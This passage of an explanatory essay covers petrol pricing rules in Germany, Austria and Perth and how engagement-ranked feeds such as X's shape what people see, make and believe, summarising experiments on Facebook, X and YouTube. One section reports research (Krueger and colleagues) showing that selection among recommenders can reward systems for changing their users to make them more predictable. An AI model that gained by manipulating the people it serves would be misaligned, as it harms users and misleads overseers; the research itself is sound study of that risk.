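The rule also favours a high price at noon. A station that goes to €1.72 and finds its rival at €1.68 loses about 13 cents in the five minutes before it cuts to match. A station that chooses €1.68 when its rival chooses €1.72 soon brings them both down to €1.68, where they have to stay for a day, and this costs each of them about €19 compared with a day at €1.72. So the safe choice is to start high and come down if necessary. Before April, a station that wanted to end a round of undercutting had to raise its price first and hope the others followed, but now they can all raise their prices at noon.

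Other effects of the rule could lower prices. If drivers learn to wait for the morning, a high price at noon loses more customers, and stations must compete harder for those who wait. A program that learns by trial and error can also test only one increase a day. Jung and colleagues point out that the theory is therefore ambiguous. However, they cite a 2026 model by the economist Philipp Denter in which a rule of this kind never lowers the expected average price and may raise it.

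Austria has had a noon rule since 2011, and the evidence there is better in one respect because economists can compare Austria with countries that had no such rule. One study cited by Jung and colleagues built a "synthetic" Austria, a weighted mix of comparison markets chosen to match Austrian prices before the rule. Jung and colleagues summarise the Austrian research as showing no clear effect on average prices, and also cite a theoretical paper on how the rule could backfire. Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to be cheap to be listed, whereas Germany publishes every station's prices. If that pressure helped to keep Austrian prices down, Germany adopted the less useful part of the Austrian system. Austria tightened its rule during the 2026 crisis. In March, a government speaker announced that stations would be able to raise prices only three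 times a week (Austrian Bundesrat, 2026).

Western Australia's rule is stricter because it also restricts cuts. Since 2001, stations there have had to report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. In the petrol example, this should make coordination much harder. A station that undercuts its rival keeps the advantage all day and gains €21.60, as in the earlier example where the rival needs a day to react. A station that raises its price to €1.72 while its rival stays at €1.68 loses €38.40 before it can lower it again.

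In 2007 Australia's competition authority reported that petrol in Perth, the state capital, had become about 1.9 cents a litre cheaper relative to the large eastern cities since the rule began. Supermarket chains had entered the fuel trade in the same years, so the cause is uncertain. The stations also eventually learned to coordinate. In a 2019 study of 15 years of daily prices at Perth's stations, the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that BP, the largest chain, began to experiment with regular price jumps and from about 2010 led the market into a weekly pattern. Prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by about two cents a day. Margins rose because everyone knew which day to raise prices, and no station had to charge more than its rivals while waiting for them to follow. Chains could check that their rivals were following by using the same public database that helped drivers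 find cheap petrol.

The Perth stations took about a decade to reach this pattern, and people rather than learning programs led the change. A timing rule may therefore work at first and stop working once sellers adapt. A 29-day study could not detect this, even with a perfect control group.

### Acting on the price itself

Germany's next step is a temporary price cap, planned for January 2027. If the cap is low enough, it will limit prices whether sellers have agreed on them, learned to punish price cuts or misread their data. A fuel tax cut costs the state money, as the economist Ralf Dewenter told Koch, while a cap can force companies to give up part of their margin. According to Auto Bild's *Was bringt der neue Spritpreisdeckel?*, the cabinet made the cap stricter than planned and included motorway stations. Experts had said the earlier draft would make a real difference mainly at one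 time of day, according to *Experten*, a news report from November 2026. They presumably meant the noon peak. A cap set above most prices would not affect the rest of the day, and could even give stations a common target at noon.

A regulator could instead fine sellers whose prices stay high for long periods. In the petrol example, each station earns 80 cents an hour more at €1.72 than at €1.68. Fining each station slightly more than that for every hour both stay above €1.68 would make the higher price less profitable than the lower one. The regulator would not need to find an agreement, inspect any code or prove a threat. The fine would depend on what both stations charge, unlike a test of one station's share of the harm.

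But like an auditor of regret, it would need to know the stations' costs. If it believed they paid €1.62 a litre when they actually paid €1.60, it would mistake €1.70 for the competitive price. At €1.70 each station earns €7.00 an hour, so a two-cent error would let them keep three-quarters of the extra profit. If it underestimated their costs instead, it would fine two stations that were competing as hard as they could.

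German law now addresses this in a different part of the trade. The March 2026 fuel package includes new powers against abuse in the markets that supply petrol stations, such as refining and wholesale. A supplier under investigation must prove its own costs and, if they are well above what is usual in the market, show that they are reasonable.

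## How engagement ranking changes what people see, make and want

A regulator can compare the price of petrol with its cost. A feed's effect on its users is harder to judge, because most feeds have no price and every user gets a different list. The best example of how a feed produces that list is X, formerly Twitter, which published the working code of its "For You" feed, including the weights, in August 2026.

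### From candidate posts to a ranked list

When a user opens the app, one part of the software collects recent posts from accounts she follows, and another searches the whole network for posts that match her past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and authors she has blocked. For each post that remains, a neural network estimates the probability that she will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. In the notes that accompany the code, X (2026) gives the formula that combines these estimates:

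score = the sum, over all actions, of weight × P(action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts from a few thousand candidates and shows the user 35 of them. Her actions on those posts become part of her history, which affects her next list. The network learns what is relevant from such histories.

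Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists X's weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Negative actions have much larger weights, down to −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will act, not a count of what others have done. Social Media Today was therefore wrong to describe the weights as points per action, and others were wrong to calculate that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to make any difference.

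Suppose the woman who finished the clip about mending bicycles opens such a feed, and three posts are left to rank. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's, except that the last column lowers the weight on replies from 5 to 1.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Report | Score | Score if replies count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
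| Argument about helmets | 4% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.217 | 0.057 |
| Dog in a bicycle basket | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.114 |

The argument comes first with X's weights, almost entirely because she might reply to it, and last with the lower weight. Her tastes and the network's predictions are the same in both columns, so the change in order comes from a number that an engineer set. If she and the person who posted the argument followed each other, X would raise the weight on replies to 20, and the post would score 0.82.

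X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, posts from strangers keep 75%, and one post by a little-known author may move up to about fifteenth place. These numbers date quickly because platforms often change their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of an earlier release. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The new models are supposed to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) calls the effect on users' feeds uncertain. Outsiders can't check that the live site runs exactly the published code.

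### Learning from behaviour the feed has shaped

A feed learns only from reactions to what it has shown. If it never shows a user any gardening videos, its log will contain no sign that she might enjoy them. The feedback is stronger if seeing something also changes how much she likes it. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled one user and one recommender to find out how strong this effect could become.

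The user has a level of interest in each item, μ, and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 2 gives 88%. In the simulations, each item also has a step of between −0.01 and 0.01. A click moves her interest by that step, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount the other way. If an item's step is 0.01 and her interest in it is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average at first and reaches 2 after roughly 160 showings. If her interest had started at −1, it would have fallen at the same rate. Jiang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, her interest in an item that the recommender keeps showing will eventually pass any limit in one direction or the other, which they call degeneracy.

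Five recommenders then each chose from 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 rounds. Four soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth picked items at random and still changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard methods that had to learn from clicks. Adding a little random error to its choices sped this up further, because the errors uncovered items that changed the user's interests in larger steps. Only larger errors slowed it down. The best remedies were to keep showing random items and to keep adding new ones.

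The result depends heavily on the assumption that clicks increase interest, but people also get bored. In a simpler version of the model, interest in the next round is (1 + k) times current interest plus a constant, and for any k between −2 and 0 it settles at a stable level however often the item appears. That seems a fair description of someone who tires of bicycle repairs after seeing many of them. The model therefore shows how a feed could push interests to extremes in users whose interests already reinforce themselves, but not how many such users there are. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

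### Gaining by changing the users

In Jiang and colleagues' model, most of the recommenders change the user by accident while serving her what she currently likes. But a recommender that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks can also score better if its users become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in the data it later receives. The algorithm may change what its users want or which people use it. A news site that puts inflammatory stories at the top may drive moderate readers away. Those who stay are more alike, so the site's predictions improve even though it serves nobody better.

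A recommender trained only on the next click should not learn to give up a click today for more predictable users next month. The incentive to do so exists, but ordinary training hides it. Krueger and colleagues studied what would reveal it, starting with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Whatever the program did last round, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation stands for investing in the future, which these programs were not supposed to do because their training counted only the current round.

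The programs defected under ordinary training, as intended. Many stopped defecting when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at each comparison, so their copies spread, although no program had learned to look ahead. Some Q-learning programs cooperated even without this selection, in three of five runs, because their next move was usually the same as their last. Pricing programs without memory reach high prices through a similar accident when they reprice at the same time.

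The next experiment used a toy news service. Showing a reader an article always raised her interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Recommenders that went through the selection process learned faster and predicted clicks better than the others. But readers' interests also changed faster and further with them, and usually only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. For the same accuracy, selection produced more change among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time and less among weaker ones.

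The experiment shows that the way engineers choose between systems can reward changing people, even when the stated target is only to predict clicks. It is not evidence that real feeds change people, because Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of change into this service. A company that runs several versions of its feed for a few months and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing a crude form of the same selection. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the programs between environments, so that none of them benefits from changes it has made. This worked well in the game but not in the news service.

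### Making what the feed rewards

Both models leave out the people who make the videos. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned that an update to Facebook's feed was favouring junk and divisive content, and political messaging in Poland became more negative after the same update. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) cite these reports in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* to motivate a model in which creators compete for a fixed pool of attention.

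Each creator picks a mix of features for a video, and the feed scores how well that mix matches each viewer's tastes. The probability that a viewer sees video i is

exp(score of i / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / τ) over all the videos

where τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the feed spreads attention. At a low temperature nearly everyone gets their best match, and at a high one the weaker matches get a good share too.

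Suppose a feed has four creators, and half its viewers care only about bicycle repair while the other half care only about racing. A pure repair video scores 1 with the repair fans and 0 with the racing fans, while an even mix scores 0.71 with both. If all four creators make mixed videos, each gets 25% of the attention. The feed's temperature sets how widely it spreads attention across videos with different scores. At a temperature of 0.1, a creator who switches to pure repair gets 86% of the repair fans' attention, or 43% of the total. At a temperature of 1, she gets only 22.5% of the total, less than if she had kept making mixed videos. Hron and colleagues prove more generally that creators gather around the average viewer when a feed spreads attention widely enough.

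Jiang and colleagues recommend showing people more random items, which slows the narrowing of each person's interests. But in Hron and colleagues' model, this also pushes creators towards the same broadly appealing content, so there may be less variety to show.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan et al., 2022) examines when separate genres form if creators can choose quality too, and production cost is quality raised to a power β. With the same two groups of viewers, a mixed video needs about 1.41 times the quality of a specialised one to please its audience equally well. If β is 1, the mixed video costs 1.41 times as much to make and reaches twice as many people, so a creator does better to mix. If β is 3, it costs 2.83 times as much, so a creator does better to pick one group.

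A platform would struggle to detect any of this with its usual tests, which give two groups of users different versions of the feed. Creators publish to both groups at once, so the platform can't easily assign each creator to one version, and creators may take months to adapt. Hron and colleagues therefore suggest simulating creators' responses before changing a ranking. But their simulated creators are unrealistically well informed. A real creator can change a video's title or length but seldom knows how the change will affect its score.

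These 2022 models take the algorithm as given and let creators respond. In more recent models, the platform chooses its algorithm knowing that creators will respond. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models newcomers who decide how much to invest in quality based on the exposure it will bring them. The rule for allocating exposure therefore acts as an incentive to invest, whether or not anyone designed it as one. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), the best algorithm for a platform funded by advertising recommends some content that viewers would be better off skipping, even with full information about viewers, because the exposure encourages creators to make more. X's boost for little-known authors is an exposure rule of this general type, though nobody outside the company knows how many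 viewers would have preferred to skip the posts it boosts. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what real creators made.

One feed can start this loop by itself if many creators depend on it. When creators film for several apps that rank videos in similar ways, the apps cause the effect together, and no single app can do much to reduce it.

### Copying the format that wins

Platforms also adapt to one another. TikTok built its success on a feed of short vertical videos, chosen mainly by predicted interest rather than by whom the user follows. Instagram launched its own version, Reels, in August 2020. YouTube began testing Shorts that September, and Snapchat added Spotlight in November.

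Suppose two apps share 100 hours of viewing, 50 each, and neither offers short clips. If only one adds them, it gets 65 hours and the other gets 35. If both add them, each gets 52. An app gains by adding clips whatever its rival does, so both add them, and each ends up with two more hours than before. By then viewers are watching clips and creators are filming them. If one app then dropped clips, it would lose about a third of its viewing hours, and its former viewers would watch clips on the other app.

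The petrol stations earn more at €1.72 because neither competes hard, whereas the apps end up with clips because they do compete hard, and neither can hold back alone without losing out to the other. More competition would help drivers by making petrol cheaper, but it might only increase the pressure on apps to copy whatever holds attention. The example doesn't show that viewers are worse off, though. Short clips may have spread because people like them, and better phones and cheaper mobile data would have helped anyway.

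Only imitation strictly requires several platforms. A company with the world's only feed would still train on behaviour it had shaped, could still gain from making its users more predictable, and would still have creators making videos to suit its ranking. In German towns with two petrol stations, by contrast, margins rose only where both had pricing software. Feeds are therefore only partly the same kind of case as pricing. If a single large feed is narrowing its users' interests, limiting that feed could in principle be enough, but it will do much less about a format that every app has copied or about creators who film for all of them.

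### Revealing tastes or changing them

A defender of feeds can answer that very little of this necessarily happens outside a model. On this view, a feed shows the woman more and more bicycle videos because it has detected that she already likes bicycles.

We can't tell from viewing records alone whether a recommender changed people's tastes or gradually discovered them. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film-recommendation site MovieLens, in which the range of films that the site recommended and users chose narrowed over time, as one would expect in either case.

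To tell whether feeds reveal tastes or change them, researchers need a measure of taste that the feed has not selected. They could randomly assign people to an engagement-ranked or chronological feed, then some months later offer everyone the same random selection of videos. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so they should choose similar videos if feeds only reveal tastes. If feeds change tastes, the groups' choices should differ, and the difference should last for a while after everyone returns to the same feed. Another test would give similar people two different recommenders. Both should end up recommending much the same things if they only discover tastes, but people's tastes could diverge if the recommenders shape them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code already includes a switch for experiments that can withhold a fixed random share of posts from particular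 viewers, but the published setting is zero.

Even without such a test, the objection is weak in its use of the word "tastes". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each person's "Following" feed, made up of posts from accounts the person chose to follow, with their "For You" feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what they disagree with. That explanation fits the published weights, which count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like.

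So if tastes are what people say they care about, X's feed reflects them poorly. It may instead reflect what people react to, which could be quite different from what they would choose to see. People who keep replying to posts that annoy them perhaps get something out of it, so a defender could argue that behaviour is the better guide to taste. The study compared feeds with the values people already held, so it can't show whether the feeds had changed those values.

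## What experiments show feeds have done to attention and opinion

Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments on the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. In most of them, engagement ranking changed what people saw or how long they stayed. Results are mixed on whether it changed what people thought.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of a ranked feed with an unranked one. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the posts in random order. Some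 took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both timelines, according to a 2023 draft by the same researchers.

The table shows how much higher the ranked timeline scored than the chronological one.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
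| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation, which here measures how much the chronological timelines differed from one another. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would move a timeline from the middle of the range to the edge of the angriest third. The ranked posts also made people feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

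The last row bears on the argument that feeds simply give people what they like. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed. Participants in this study, however, liked the ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, and they liked the ranked political posts less. But some may have said they didn't want angry posts because that answer sounds better, and rating twenty posts one by one for $10 differs from normal Twitter use. About three-quarters of the participants also leaned left.

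Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so posts by what they had asked to see. The new timeline was calmer and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that gives people what they ask for might be a more pleasant echo chamber, although the results could differ on a platform with many more posts to choose from.

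In the autumn 2024 survey of 715 X users described earlier, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap, which they reported in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well but their replies did not, which fits the idea that the ranking learns from arguments. These engagement data come from only 149 of the participants.

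### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

Both studies looked at posts and immediate reactions, which may fade within hours. To find out whether feeds change opinions, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then survey those people. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election campaign, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. More than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users took part. For three months, some of them had a chronological feed instead of the ranked one.

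People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook less uncivil content. But their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nor did their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Related trials in the same project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and these didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

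This was the best evidence available for several years, and it was reassuring, but the trial had weaknesses. Meta adjusted its normal ranking during the campaign to reduce unreliable news, as Bagchi and co-authors pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science*, so the comparison group did not have Meta's usual feed throughout. The trial also tested only the effect of turning ranking off for people who had already used it for years.

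Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and of switching it off. They worked without X's help, paying American users to keep to one of the two feeds that X already offered. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

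| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked → ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

(The first column of figures is an average score, and the others are shares of people.)

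Random assignment makes the first two rows a fair comparison, and also the last two. Turning the ranking on moved answers five to seven percentage points in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved them by one point or less. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 55th place. Turning it off had an effect of 0.02, also in a conservative direction. Judging by the reported statistics, the experiment would have detected a reversal even a third as large as the effect of turning the ranking on.

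Neither change affected people's party identification or their affective polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) shifted affective polarisation by editing a feed directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but X's ordinary ranking did not in seven weeks. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

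The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, but only 3% more liberal posts. Posts from news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed, compared with 27% of the chronological one. The conservative tilt may reflect Elon Musk's ownership of X, though Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company.

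### Can people go back?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, because users still follow them after turning the ranking off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

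Nature Asia (2026) concluded in a press summary that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". This goes further than the experiment, because no participant had the ranking turned on and then off again. The people who turned it off had been using it before the study began. Turning it off would make no difference if it had already changed their opinions for good, or if it had never influenced them. People who look for a setting and change it may also react differently from people who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues checked that age, education and other recorded traits did not explain the gap, but they acknowledge that unrecorded ones might.

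The table gives some evidence of a lasting change. After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the similarity could be a coincidence. A better test would give people the ranked feed for a few months, return half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again six months later.

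If the explanation is right, a chronological option would do more for people who have not yet used a ranked feed than for those who have. Helping people who have used one might mean asking them to review the accounts they follow. The explanation would also mean that the Meta trial could have found no effect even if years of ranking had influenced its participants. Users can undo a change to a feed setting in a second, so a safeguard that blocks only hard-to-reverse actions would allow the change, whatever happened to people's opinions afterwards.

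### Evidence that YouTube's viewers lead and the recommender follows

The best-known study of YouTube offers evidence against the suggestion, made by journalists and researchers, that its recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos. In that study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with automated accounts that imitated real viewers.

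The researchers picked 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included a good deal of far-right content, as only about 1% of all the histories did. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then kept copying the real person for another 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

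The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the ones that copied real people. The difference was small for centrist viewers but large for far-right viewers, for whom it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. The partisanship scale has a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty such videos would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Viewers who watched several far-right videos in a row did go on to watch more of them, but the recommendations did not cause this.

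In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to the viewing habits of a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. They became less common on the homepage but still appeared after 90, and the change was slower for accounts with a longer far-right history. YouTube's recommendations therefore recover fairly quickly once a viewer's choices change, but the experiment did not test whether viewers do change them.

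This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender moves ordinary people towards extremism, at least since 2019. YouTube changed its algorithm that year and said this cut viewing of borderline and harmful content by 50–70%. Nobody can now rerun the experiment on the old version. The records also leave out viewing on phones, and the accounts went through months of viewing in a few days.

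A more basic problem is that years of recommendations may have helped form the tastes behind "the viewer's own choice", since the real people whose histories the accounts copied had presumably clicked on recommendations too. The study compares a real person with someone who clicks on whatever comes up, so it can't show what the same person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. Nor does it directly contradict Gauthier and colleagues, who measured the effect of seven weeks of a different feed on opinions, because automated accounts have no opinions to change.

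### Why changing a few thousand feeds is not enough

All the studies so far also share a weakness of platforms' own ranking tests, which statisticians call interference. An experiment assumes that changing some people's feeds affects only those people. But everyone in it sees posts by the same creators, talks to the same friends and reads the same news outlets, all of whom have adapted to the feeds that most people use. In a simple form:

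change in what a person sees = effect of her own feed + effect of others' adaptation × share of all feeds that change

When an experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand participants among hundreds of millions of users, the share of feeds changed is practically zero, so the experiment measures only the effect of each participant's own feed. Changing every feed would also cause adaptation to the change, and the effect of that adaptation could be larger and could go in either direction.

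Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile, compared with 20 in a chronological feed. An experiment that moves 5,000 people to chronological feeds would find a drop of 10. But creators are still writing for millions of ranked feeds, and some of those 20 hostile posts exist only because ranking rewards them. If every feed became chronological, creators might write fewer of them, leaving 12 hostile posts per 100, a drop of 18. However, posting often gets attention in a chronological feed. If the most hostile accounts responded by posting twice as much, there might be 27 hostile posts per 100, a drop of only 3.

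Reassuring results can miss the effects that ranking has on a platform as a whole. In the Meta trial, people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had written with the ranking in mind, and they talked to friends who had ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues make this point about the trial and about their own study, since the accounts people follow partly reflect earlier recommendations. The YouTube study likewise cannot show whether recommendations have affected which videos people make.

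Experiments with alarming results have the same weakness. Gauthier and colleagues measured a shift among people who switched to X's ranking while nearly everyone else's feed stayed the same. If a whole country switched, news organisations might change how they post, and liberal activists might learn to do as well as conservative ones. People can also find the same material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite a study of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, which found that when the site shut down, its users' overall consumption of conspiracy content hardly changed because they got it from other sites. An experiment on Parler alone, with the site still running for everyone else, could have made it look much more important than it was.

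Economists studying German petrol could compare small towns where every station had the pricing software with towns where only some did. X or YouTube is closer to a single market, which makes such a comparison harder. A platform could get closer to the petrol study by changing the ranking for whole countries or language communities, chosen at random, and keeping the change long enough for creators to respond. This would take the company's cooperation and perhaps a year or two, and creators who work in several languages would still make the result less clear.

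### Where the time went

Figures for a whole platform include everyone's adaptation, but they don't show what caused it. Some of the best are in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the opinion in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta does not hold a monopoly. In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. A decade earlier, both apps had mainly shown posts from friends. Most of the time spent on both apps now goes to videos, and on Instagram most of it goes to Reels, short clips by strangers that a recommender selects.

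The figures come from Meta's own documents and supported its argument that it competes with TikTok and YouTube, but the change is too large for this possible bias to matter much. It is harder to work out how much of the change ranking caused.

The court attributes the change to six smaller shifts. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and faster, cheaper mobile data made it practical to watch videos anywhere. People also began to share personal news with friends in private group chats and posted less of it in public, so even a chronological feed would probably have lost many friends' posts.

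Yet strangers' clips would hardly have spread so far without recommenders, because a chronological feed shows only accounts the user already follows and Reels come entirely from other accounts. The apps also copied one another, so some of the change came from competition between them rather than from any one ranking formula. Some of the drop in friends' posts may itself be a response to the feed, since people have less reason to post a holiday photo if friends are unlikely to see it. Recommenders seem to have made the change possible, and engagement ranking seems to have sped it up, but any percentage would be a guess because no experiment has separated these causes.

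According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), the court treated the move to strangers' videos as a response to what consumers prefer. The main evidence of that preference is time spent, but people can spend time on things they would rather not do.

### Use that people would rather avoid

Weak self-control is one reason people use social media as much as they do. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them limit their own screen time. They set limits and cut their use by about a sixth, which suggests they had wanted to use their phones less. Others were paid to use social media less for a few weeks and kept using it less after the payments stopped, a sign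 that use is partly a habit. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That share depends on the model, so the fall in use when people could limit themselves is firmer evidence.

A person with perfect self-control may also use an app that she wishes did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They began with the usual way of valuing a free product, asking each student for the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A random draw could make the offer real, so a student who exaggerated might miss out on a payment she would have accepted.

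The students then considered an offer in which the researchers would try to get most students at their college, including them, to deactivate their accounts at the same time. They could ask for money to accept this or pay to make it happen. In the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid $28 for most students to leave together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

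Compared with a world without TikTok, a student is $28 worse off when everyone uses it, herself included, and $87 worse off if she alone leaves. She therefore stays, and an economist who sees only that choice records a benefit of $59. That figure correctly measures the benefit of using TikTok over being the only one who doesn't, which is so unpleasant because TikTok is popular. An earlier abstract of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) gives the fear of missing out as an important reason.

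This method partly avoids the interference problem because the second offer asks people to value a change for their whole college, instead of measuring what happens when one person's feed changes. But it records expectations, and students may be wrong about how they would feel after four weeks without TikTok. They may also doubt that nearly everyone would leave, or think that the app is bad for others. College students live unusually close to their friends, so the trap may be weaker for older or more scattered people.

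The results also concern the whole product, and ranking is only one part of it. A chat app without a recommender could trap people in the same way if everyone at a college used it. To find out how much the ranking matters, the researchers could make students a third offer, in which everyone at the college keeps TikTok but gets a chronological feed. If students would pay nearly as much for that as for TikTok to disappear, the ranking would be most of the problem.

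## Limits that platforms set on their own feeds

A platform can keep its recommender but rank less strictly for engagement by lowering a weight, demoting one kind of post or adding a measure of satisfaction. These are per-system constraints, like those proposed for pricing programs, but the company sets them on its own product, checks them with its own data and can drop them at any time.

### Facebook's points for conversation

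In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed his product managers' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to one another, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

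Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction (including the angry face) five, and a significant comment or message 30. Facebook adjusted these points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Reactions counted for more than likes because Facebook took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

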